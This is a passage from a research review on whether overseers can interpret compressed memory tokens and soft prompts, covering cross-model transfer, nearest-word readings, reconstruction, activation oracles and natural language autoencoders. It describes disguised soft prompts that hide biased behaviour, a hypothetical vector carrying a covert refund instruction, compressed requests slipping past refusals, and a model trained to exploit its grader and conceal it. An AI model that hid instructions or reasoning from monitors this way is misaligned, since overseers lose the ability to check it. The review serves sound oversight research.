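A less encouraging result comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Say More with Less*, a different team from the one that surveyed prompt compression. They took two existing compressors, the gist model of Mu and colleagues and an AutoCompressor, and trained a linear layer to convert the vectors for FlanT5, a model from Google. They compared the results with their own system, Gist-COCO, which they trained specifically for FlanT5. The figures are for the large version of the model:

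| Input to FlanT5 besides the question or task | PopQA | TriviaQA | Unfamiliar instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| AutoCompressor vectors, converted | 5.8 | 19.1 | 12.2 |
| Gist vectors, converted | 9.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Gist-COCO vectors | 32.0 | 57.3 | 30.1 |
| Full text | 46.0 | 67.1 | 32.3 |

PopQA and TriviaQA test how well a model answers questions about retrieved passages, and the last column measures word overlap with a reference answer. The converted vectors gave almost no benefit. The gist result for instructions is the most informative, because Mu and colleagues' own model worked nearly as well from gist tokens as from whole instructions. After conversion, the same kind of vectors gave FlanT5 about 4% of the benefit of the instructions. The gist results for passages are weaker evidence, since Mu and colleagues trained their compressor on short instructions,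 not documents.

There are several possible reasons why OLMo's converter worked and this one didn't. Mu et al. and Chevalier et al. retrained their decoders, which favours vectors that only those decoders can use, while ARC-Encoder had to work with frozen ones. FlanT5 also has a separate encoder for its input, whereas OLMo, Llama and Mistral share the same general architecture. Or the linear layer's training may have gone badly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a linear layer doesn't always work.

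Li and colleagues had more success when they converted the vectors to words. In Gist-COCO, a trained copy of FlanT5's encoder turns a passage and a question into a few gist vectors, which the frozen FlanT5 decoder can use. They had that decoder write the vectors as text and gave the text to Llama models, which could not have taken the vectors directly. Llama-7B scored 34.9 on PopQA with these short texts, 22.8 with no added text and 43.3 with the full passages. The short texts therefore gave 59% of the improvement that the full passages gave, at under 1% of their length.

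However, Gist-COCO's compressor receives the question along with the passage. When the question was who directed the film *Page 3*, the text it produced was just the director's name. Llama could copy this answer without using anything else from the passage. This is little help to an overseer who wants to ask new questions about a stored contract, because Gist-COCO would have compressed the contract using an earlier question.

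### Moving soft prompts between models

Researchers have tested unchanged transfer with soft prompts, which encode a task instead of a document. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, wanted customers to be able to train a prompt on a small model at home and then use it with a provider's large model, without handing over private data. The small model was a two-layer version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained to imitate the full one. They trained prompts of 100 vectors on it for four classification tasks, and measured the full model's accuracy in per cent:

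| Task | No prompt | Small model's prompt, unchanged | After re-tuning | Prompt trained on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Tweets | 44.5 | 41.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| News topics (AriseTV) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 53.1 | 33.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

The full model did worse with the unchanged prompts than with no prompt on every task, even though one model was built to imitate the other.

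Re-tuning recovered between 60% and 87% of the gain from a prompt trained on the full model, taking the better of two public datasets for each task. The procedure adjusts the small model's prompt using public texts unrelated to the customer's data, without the private examples used to produce the original prompt. It trains the prompt so that the full model makes the same predictions as the prompted small model, and so that adding the prompt changes both models' predictions in the same direction.

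To test whether the imitation training mattered, Wang and colleagues built another two-layer model with the same design and starting weights, but trained it directly on books instead of on the full model's outputs. Prompts worked about as well on this model for most tasks but transferred less well. After re-tuning, accuracy was 85.4 instead of 90.0 on film reviews and 45.7 instead of 61.2 on tweets. Two models that perform equally well can thus differ in how well vectors transfer, depending on how similar the models' internal representations are.

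Transferring vectors unchanged worked better in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. They trained one to three vectors per dataset to help a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, locate objects in specialised images such as aerial photographs. They then loaded the vectors into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors raised the newer model's score (out of 100) on 13 of 20 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered it on the other 7, by an average of 3.1 points.

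Over all 20 datasets, the newer model's average rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while the original model reached 14.7 with the same vectors. The size of the gain is uncertain because these were single runs, and the paper reports that results vary by 20 to 28% between random seeds. In another comparison, the paper gives the average for the same transfer as 11.6, which differs from 10.7 by more than the reported gain.

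The researchers also compared the vectors with a description in words. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, with the soft prompt active, to describe the objects in its training images, and condensed the answers into a written instruction. When they gave each version to Qwen3.5-9B, the raw vectors scored higher on 18 of the 20 datasets, averaging 11.6 against 9.3 for the instruction.

The written instruction was a poor baseline, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that vectors can transfer between models better than words. With the instruction, Qwen3.5-9B averaged less than the 9.9 it scored with no added prompt. On the original model, instructions produced by the same procedure without any soft prompt had scored almost as well (12.2 against 12.5), so the text contained little of what the vectors had learned. The comparison shows that a related model could use some of what the text left out.

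It is unclear why these vectors partly transferred and Wang and colleagues' did not. Both Qwen models are full-sized members of one family, while a two-layer model may respond to prompts in ways that a 32-layer model does not. The Qwen vectors also started as the embedding of a blank space, and their nearest words changed little during training. Vectors that stay close to ordinary embeddings may have a similar effect in another model of the same family. If so, LatentPress's memory tokens, which start as averages of word embeddings, might also transfer better than most.

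### Linear maps between models

Research on models' internal activations helps to explain why a simple adapter can work. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied steering vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as happiness. Researchers find a steering vector by comparing activations for texts that do and don't express the concept. Adding the vector to the model's activations shifts its output towards the concept.

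To move a steering vector from one model to another, they ran the same sentences through both and used least squares to find the matrix T that best converts the source model's activations Λₛ into the target model's activations Λₜ:

T = argmin ‖Λₜ − ΛₛT‖

For the concept of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, Llama-2-7B gave answers that fit the concept a probability of 64% with no steering and 91% with its own vector. With a vector from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was 91% after conversion and 56% without conversion. Across seven concepts, nearly all the unconverted vectors gave a probability of around 50%, which is chance for questions with two options. Only these two of the paper's three main models have activations of the same length, so the researchers could not try unconverted vectors with the third.

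A matrix fitted on sentences about one concept usually worked for other concepts too, so an overseer might be able to fit a map on harmless text and then use it on content that text never mentioned. But an approximate conversion could lose the dates, names and amounts that a memory token has to specify, whereas a steering vector only has to push the output in roughly the right direction.

In a harder test, Gorbett and Jana (*Ventriloquist LLMs*, 2026) mapped the activations of Qwen2.5-7B linearly into the space of Llama-3-8B and used Llama's output layer to produce the words. With activations from the last layer, this hybrid answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, about as many as Qwen alone. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network, it answered none correctly. Among larger models, hybrids wrote much better text when the two models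 split text into tokens in similar ways.

The zeros may partly result from the set-up, because an output layer normally receives only last-layer activations. But the success came at the network's output, while memory tokens enter at its input. It shows that two models can represent their next-word predictions in similar forms, but provides very little evidence about whether one model could use the other's compressed documents.

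### How far "only one decoder" is true

At least one compressor, ARC-Encoder, produces vectors that a language model it wasn't trained with can use. OLMo had no part in ARC-Encoder's training but still answered many questions from its vectors through a linear map. Pilchen and colleagues, who developed ARC-Encoder, warn people who handle medical or legal documents that compressed vectors don't guarantee confidentiality.

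Without a trained adapter, one model probably can't use memory tokens made for another in most pairs of models, but the evidence is indirect. Neither Pilchen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues reports feeding memory tokens made for one decoder to a different decoder unchanged. Other teams tried transferring task prompts and concept directions unchanged. Most of these transfers failed, and the one that partly succeeded was between two closely related models. Compressed documents could transfer worse, because they carry more detail than a task prompt, or better, because one consistent rule produces them all.

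An overseer's options depend mainly on access to the compressor. With access, they can train an adapter for a model they trust, though the result would be of limited use. Even with vectors at a compression ratio of only 4, OLMo got more than half of the SQuAD questions wrong. That level of accuracy might be enough to establish what a contract is about, but it is too low to rely on for details such as the termination date.

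An overseer who lacks the compressor but can run the original decoder could borrow Wang and colleagues' idea and train new vectors that make a trusted model imitate that decoder's answers. This gives up the main advantage of a second reader, because if the original decoder misreports a clause, the new vectors will make the trusted model misreport it too. An adapter trained on known texts doesn't have this weakness, because its targets come from the texts and not from the suspect decoder.

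## Whether a person can read the vectors directly or by asking the decoder

An overseer can try to find out what a stored vector contains in three ways that don't require training an adapter or any other network: looking up the word nearest to the vector, having the decoder write out the text, and asking the decoder what the vector means.

In an invented example, a compressor has turned a customer record of about 30 tokens into a single memory token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The record reads "Maria Lopes, account 40718265, lives in Porto, prefers phone calls, awaiting a refund of 60 euros". The overseer has the vector and can run the frozen decoder, but does not have the record.

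### The nearest word

The simplest method compares the vector m with every row eᵥ of the decoder's embedding table and picks the word with the largest dot product:

w(m) = argmaxᵥ eᵥ·m

For the customer record, this gives one word. Even if that word were "refund", nearly everything else in the record would be missing. The overseer could list the 30 nearest words instead, but the list would have no grammar or order.

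Early results with soft prompts were mildly encouraging. Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a trained vector usually had closely related meanings, which was not true of random vectors. Later in 2021, however, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using a loss with two terms:

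L = L_task + γ · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − e(sᵢ)‖²

The first term rewards doing a task well. The second pulls each of the n vectors pᵢ towards the embedding of the corresponding word sᵢ in a sentence unrelated to the task, and γ sets the weight of this second term. Of the 62 sentences used, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 came at random from a large collection of text.

| Task | Accuracy of ordinary soft prompts | Accuracy of disguised soft prompts | Overlap of nearest words with the chosen sentence |
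|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Fact or opinion | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One of these soft prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Soft prompts whose nearest words described the correct task lost about as much accuracy as those with irrelevant words. Khashabi and colleagues explain that each word is the nearest one to every point in a region containing infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region. Training a soft prompt to have chosen nearest words reduced accuracy less in larger models, with a relative drop of 1.2% in the smallest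 GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés and shows customers its harmless nearest words, while the vectors disadvantage a minority group. But they made their misleading prompts on purpose, using a second training term that ordinary training lacks, so the experiment shows that such prompts can exist, not that they are common. The nearest words also sometimes hinted at the real task. In one example from the five-label film-review task, they matched the intended sentence except for "terrible", which is one of the task's labels.

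Later work found that the nearest words of ordinary soft prompts are usually meaningless. *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) reported that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, so comparing them with words may mislead. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes four vectors trained to make a model concise. Their nearest words were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean meaning "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". The cosine similarities were around 0.09, so each vector was almost at right angles to its nearest word.

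In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a reading faithful if its words capture what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand it. The disguised prompts have readings that are scrutable but not faithful. According to Patel and colleagues, the nearest words to ordinary soft prompts are neither, because they are gibberish and a model given them instead of the vectors loses the entire gain in performance.

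They also tried to train prompts that meet both requirements, using a method that searches for prompts made of real words. They rewarded it for accuracy on film reviews and for text to which a language model assigns a high probability. With no reward for probable text, the best five-word prompt scored 81%, and an example was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". With a small reward for it, accuracy fell to 71%, and the example was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". Text can evidently be probable without being meaningful. The experiment used a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose with readable prompts.

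These failures may occur because soft prompts do not work the way sentences do. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) reports that soft prompts act through different internal mechanisms from written instructions or worked examples, and have most of their effect in the later layers. If so, a soft prompt may have no equivalent sentence that its nearest words could spell out.

These experiments all used task prompts. The closest test on compressed documents is in *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind SAC), which measured the cosine similarity between each memory token and the embeddings of the words in the source text. With a compressor called PCC, which has a frozen Llama decoder, each memory token was most similar to one continuous stretch of the text. The pattern was sharper with the paper's own compressor, which lets each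 memory token attend only to one stretch of text and the earlier memory tokens. The paper found no visible pattern with ICAE.

So some compressors produce vectors that measurably resemble their sources. *PISCO* (2025), which describes a compressor with a retrained decoder, claims that memory tokens don't specialise in this way when the decoder is frozen. Liu and colleagues note that their finding contradicts this. But the comparison requires the source text, which the overseer in the example lacks, and it shows only which part of a document a vector came from, not which words were there. Finding the words nearest to each vector might reveal more with LatentPress, whose memory tokens start as averages of word embeddings.

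### Having the decoder write out the text

If the compressor's training included reconstruction, the overseer can give the decoder the vector and the signal used in that training, such as ICAE's special token, and have it write out the record. Unlike the nearest-word method, this uses all of the decoder's layers and can turn one vector into many words. Researchers have tested this method extensively on compressed text.

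A correct reconstruction is strong evidence of what the vector contains. If the decoder writes Maria Lopes's eight-digit account number correctly, the number almost certainly came from the vector, because the frozen decoder has never received her record and a random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

Ge and colleagues tested ICAE after its first training stage, before they tuned it on questions and instructions. With 128 memory tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced texts of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score was still above 0.98, but the typical output matched the original exactly for only about the first 60% of its length.

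The errors suggest that the decoder guesses some of the output, which stays fluent even where the content is wrong. In one passage, "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves". Later, a statement that one learning method behaves similarly to another became a claim that it "behaves like us to the same extent".

Ge and colleagues also compressed meaningless text. In one version, they replaced each token with the next entry in the vocabulary, which removes all ordinary grammar but preserves the information, because anyone can reverse the change. For texts of 512 tokens, the results were:

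| Text | Loss per token | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary text with every token shifted by one | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Random tokens | 4.55 | 0.2 |

ICAE therefore depends heavily on text being predictable. The result could reflect the encoder as well as the decoder's guessing, because the encoder had no training on unpredictable text either and may have failed to store it. Either way, an overseer would probably struggle to recover the account number, the part of the customer record they would most want, because it is close to random text.

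The surrounding text can also affect the output. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* reports that the same codes produced different text in different contexts, though its system uses discrete codes instead of free vectors.

Even if the decoder reconstructs the text perfectly, the vector may have other effects. The vector holds 65,536 bits, while the record needs at most 540. In principle, the same vector could also make the decoder approve any refund that Maria Lopes requests, and the decoder would not necessarily reveal this when signaled to write out the text. Someone could try to build such a vector by replacing the distance term in Khashabi and colleagues' loss with a reconstruction loss. How well this would work for compressed documents is an open question.

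The extra effect can be unintentional. When Nguyen and Lin compressed requests, models complied with some that they would have refused as text, and correctly reconstructing a request would not have revealed this.

A failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the information is missing from the vectors. SAC and Boa are not trained to reconstruct text, so their decoders might be able to answer questions from the vectors even if they can't reproduce the text.

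### Asking the decoder what the vector means

An overseer can also put the vector into an ordinary question. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with invented words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They froze a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and trained only the embedding of a new word, which they placed in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They separately trained a word for each of seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. The model could then often describe what a word meant, although its training examples contained no descriptions. For the word that produced wrong answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

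A language model can easily invent an explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues added a test called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's description of it and measured how much the answers still changed. The trained vectors closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. Long descriptions closed 83%, and the first one-word synonym the model offered closed 25%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and it may sometimes have relied on the style of those answers instead of their content. The researchers suspect this happened with a word trained to make Gemma overuse "like".

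Some synonyms passed the test but made no sense to people. Gemma's synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 to 4. In Patel and colleagues' terms, "lack" is fairly faithful but not scrutable, the reverse of a disguised soft prompt.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) presents InSPEcT, a method for getting a model to describe a soft prompt from its internal activations. InSPEcT first runs the model on the soft prompt and copies the activations at one layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt, which lists descriptions of unrelated tasks followed by a row of placeholders, and replaces the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the copied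 ones. The model continues the text, ideally with a description of the task that the soft prompt encodes.

They trained twelve soft prompts for each task, each 7 to 56 vectors long, and used Llama chat models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They scored each description by the share of the task's labels it contained and by its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label and had overlap scores of 0.8 to 0.9. One for film reviews was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Longer and more accurate soft prompts generally had better descriptions. They omitted one of the five tasks, identifying the type of answer a question needs, because its accuracy and descriptions were both poor.

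Part of this success may arise because a soft prompt that makes a model answer "World", "Sports", "Business" or "Technology" also makes those words more likely in any text, even if the model has nothing like a description of the task. When Ramati and colleagues left the second prompt empty, the news prompt did produce lists of topics. But the film-review prompt led the model to write about a reviewer's opinion of a movie, which the labels "positive" and "negative" don't fully explain.

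The descriptions also did badly as replacements for the vectors. In Ramati and colleagues' examples, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on film reviews, from 96% to 62% on fact or opinion, and from 95% to 8.4% on news topics. The last figure is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, so the model probably wasn't answering with the labels at all. The researchers did not intend the descriptions to be used this way, but an overseer who doesn't know the task has no reference description to compare the outputs with, and would have to decide which of several to believe.

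Their most useful result for an overseer is about hidden bias. They trained ten soft prompts on a dataset in which some words are misleading clues to the answer, then asked which features the model used for each label. When the output named these words, the soft prompt's predictions tended to be biased. When it didn't, they showed no bias on average. InSPEcT thus detected a bias that the prompts had picked up by accident, though the researchers already knew which words to look for.

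A later experiment suggests that the way a vector is trained affects how well a model can describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports training four vectors for a frozen 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, by distillation from the same model given a written instruction. The vectors either came before the user's message, as is usual, or filled the gap in short sentence frames such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", which varied during training.

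For an instruction to be concise, the vectors trained without a frame and those trained with one both copied the behaviour well, closing 97% and 99% of the gap between the two models' predictions, respectively. When asked to describe the vectors trained without a frame, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite" and a muddled sentence about summarising the instruction concisely. With the frame, its answers included the original instruction, "Be concise". For an instruction to reply in Spanish, the vectors trained without a frame made the model describe them in Spanish, so the behaviour interfered with the description. With the frame, the model answered "Please respond in Spanish".

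The experiment also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, of which only a small fraction are active at once. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features at a middle layer. The vectors trained without a frame activated 5 of these, and those trained with one activated 36, including features for brevity. Since 36 is only 7% of 532, matching behaviour and a correct description don't require closely matching activations.

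Sentence frames worked less well on a behaviour that had no written instruction. The experiment changed the model's activations directly to make it write like a brooding literary narrator, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The soft prompts closed 66% of the gap with the frame, compared with 76% without it. The descriptions included a plausible "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but also "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which seems to refer to something the model made up. The experiment shows that a readable soft prompt is possible, but two written instructions and one small model are too few to show that sentence frames reliably produce one.

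None of these three studies tested compressed documents. Their vectors encode a task, a style or an instruction, which a few words can describe, while a customer record consists of details. An overseer can ask the decoder for Maria Lopes's account number, since compressors are designed to let the decoder answer such questions. But that only helps with things the overseer thinks to ask about, and the decoder may make up information it doesn't find in the vectors.

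### Checking a reading of the customer record

Suppose the methods give these invented results:

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Nearest word | "refunds" |
| Reconstruction | "Maria Lopes, account 40718265, lives in Lisbon, prefers phone calls, awaiting a refund of 60 euros" |
| Asking what the vector means | "A customer who is waiting for money" |

Plug-in evaluation would quickly show that the first and last outputs are incomplete. The overseer replaces the vector with the word or the description and asks the decoder for the account number. The decoder can answer from the vector but not from either replacement.

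The reconstruction passes this test, but it has the wrong city. To look for guesses, the overseer can compare how probable each part of the output is with and without the vector. For the t-th part of the reconstruction ĉ, the vector's contribution in bits is

gₜ = log₂ p(ĉₜ | m, ĉ₁…ĉₜ₋₁) − log₂ p(ĉₜ | ĉ₁…ĉₜ₋₁)

If the decoder gives the account number a probability of 0.9 with the vector and 1 in 100 million without it, the vector contributes 26.4 bits, so the decoder did not guess the number. For "Lisbon", the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.4, because the customer has a Portuguese name. The vector then contributes only 0.3 bits, so the overseer knows that the city may be the decoder's own assumption. The test can miss errors where the decoder confuses two details that are both in the vector, such as the buyer and the seller in a contract, because the vector could contribute many bits to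 both.

An overseer who can also run the compressor can test the reconstruction better by compressing it and comparing the result with the stored vector, because a compressor normally gives the same text the same vector. If the reconstruction wrongly says "Lisbon", its vector should differ slightly from the stored one. The overseer can then try Braga, Faro and Porto until the vectors match, apart from rounding errors. This is practical for a record with one doubtful word, but a contract with a hundred doubtful words would have far too many combinations to try blindly.

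An exact match would also make it very unlikely that the stored vector contains an extra instruction about refunds, because the compressor produced the same vector from the record alone. But a compressor that adds the instruction to every record would still produce a match, because it would add the instruction again during the test. To detect that, the overseer would have to give the decoder the record once as text and once as a vector, make the same requests each time, and compare the answers. This can reveal a difference only on the requests the overseer tries.

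## Models trained to translate internal vectors into English

An unmodified decoder gives patchy answers when an overseer asks it what a vector means, partly because it was never trained to do this. The overseer can instead train a separate language model, called a verbaliser, to describe vectors in ordinary language. Researchers developed verbalisers to read a model's activations. Memory tokens are a different kind of vector, but a language model can process them too.

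### Asking a second model about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know what a model represented internally while it processed a film review. The auditor runs the model on the review and copies its activations v₁…v_K from one layer. The prompt for the oracle then contains the layer's number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one copied activation at each placeholder:

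hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula scales each added vector to the length of hᵢ, so the oracle can take activations from layers with very different scales. The remaining layers process the sum, and the oracle writes an answer.

Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with LoRA weights added. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the model had received, and others are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks. In the rest, the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one H100 chip.

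The hardest tests used models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle's training had included no activations from models fine-tuned in this way. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. With models that secretly followed a coded instruction, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than simply having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...", which requires no access to activations.

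### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Questions with known answers are hard to write when nobody knows what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid them by training two models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word embedding and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

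L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, and the two models learn to convert activations into these summaries and back. Without this stage, the verbaliser produced nonsense, because it had never received an inner activation as input. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description earns more reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to h. The reconstructor also learns from these descriptions.

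The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be in English. In early runs without the first stage, some of them became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The first stage and a penalty for drifting from its writing style keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

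They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing that average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The first stage of training reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8, so even after full training the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variation.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

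Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the message contained any plausible clue, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

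They also checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. The method can also miss suspicions that the model states in its text. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than a simple check of the text did.

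In a harder test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its makers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. Agents that could use the descriptions identified the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on the choice of layer, because descriptions of a later layer mentioned the individual quirks but not their common cause.

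The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names, quotations or other details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means. That is reasonable for investigating a model's behaviour, but an overseer who wants Maria Lopes's account number needs the kind of detail that the method gets wrong.

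### Enough to identify a vector but not to describe it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee truer descriptions. A description can contain enough information to pick out one activation while giving a wrong account of what that activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot.

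Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their measure changes as expected when they make a test look more realistic or push the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The experiments are evidence that some relevant state exists, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

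Denamganaï (2026) tested this distinction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The test used the reconstructor to convert competing descriptions into vectors, then chose the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. It chose the correct description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

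The experiment covered one released verbaliser and treated its own description as the true one, although such descriptions often contain errors. That could make the method look worse than it is. Still, the result is expected given the loss. Training never compares a true description with a nearly identical false one, so swapping the buyer and the seller in a description may barely change the reconstructed vector. Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training.

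### A concept that the oracle stops naming

An oracle trained on one particular model ought to become an expert on it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with its own secret word, and trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. They then asked different oracles to name the secret words:

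| Activations used to train the oracle | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for the copies that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the game. All the oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

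A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the activations inside an oracle that failed to output it. Removing parts of the oracle's extra training suggested that the failure came from its middle and later layers. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training example but no question called for it. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the vectors lack it.

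### Whether the original text would reveal as much

Auditors who study activations usually have the text that produced them, so a verbaliser helps them only if it reveals something the text does not. Sceptics suspect that verbalisers often just guess nearby text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) answer this objection with another Taboo experiment in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' released verbalisers without retraining them.

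The three copies of each model received the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. Within the prompt, the descriptions named a copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. A verbaliser that only guessed at the text could not have produced this difference, because the text was the same for every copy.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers more mixed evidence. Qwen3-8B had to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The paper also cites later work by Karvonen's group in which adding information from several activation-based methods, including natural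 language autoencoders, to the transcript did not improve predictions of whether changing the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

This doubt largely disappears for compressed text. An overseer who has 50 vectors but not the contract they encode mostly needs the text back, so a verbaliser that only recovered it would be useful, even though the same result counts as a failure in ordinary interpretability research.

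### More accurate descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by feeding the verbaliser with activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. They ended training with a short phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

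Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. By step 500, the reconstructions were still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing how the model solved mathematical problems and when a book was written. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that training optimises something other than what an auditor cares about.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026; not the FlexComp team) is closer to what an overseer of compressors needs, because it aims to recover the text itself. The researchers ran a frozen model on English texts of up to 64 tokens and kept only the activation at each text's last token. They then trained a translator on about 166,000 examples to write out the text from that one vector. In further training, the translator wrote eight versions of each text, and a separate model answered questions from them. The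 translator learned to prefer versions that supported correct answers and preserved names and numbers.

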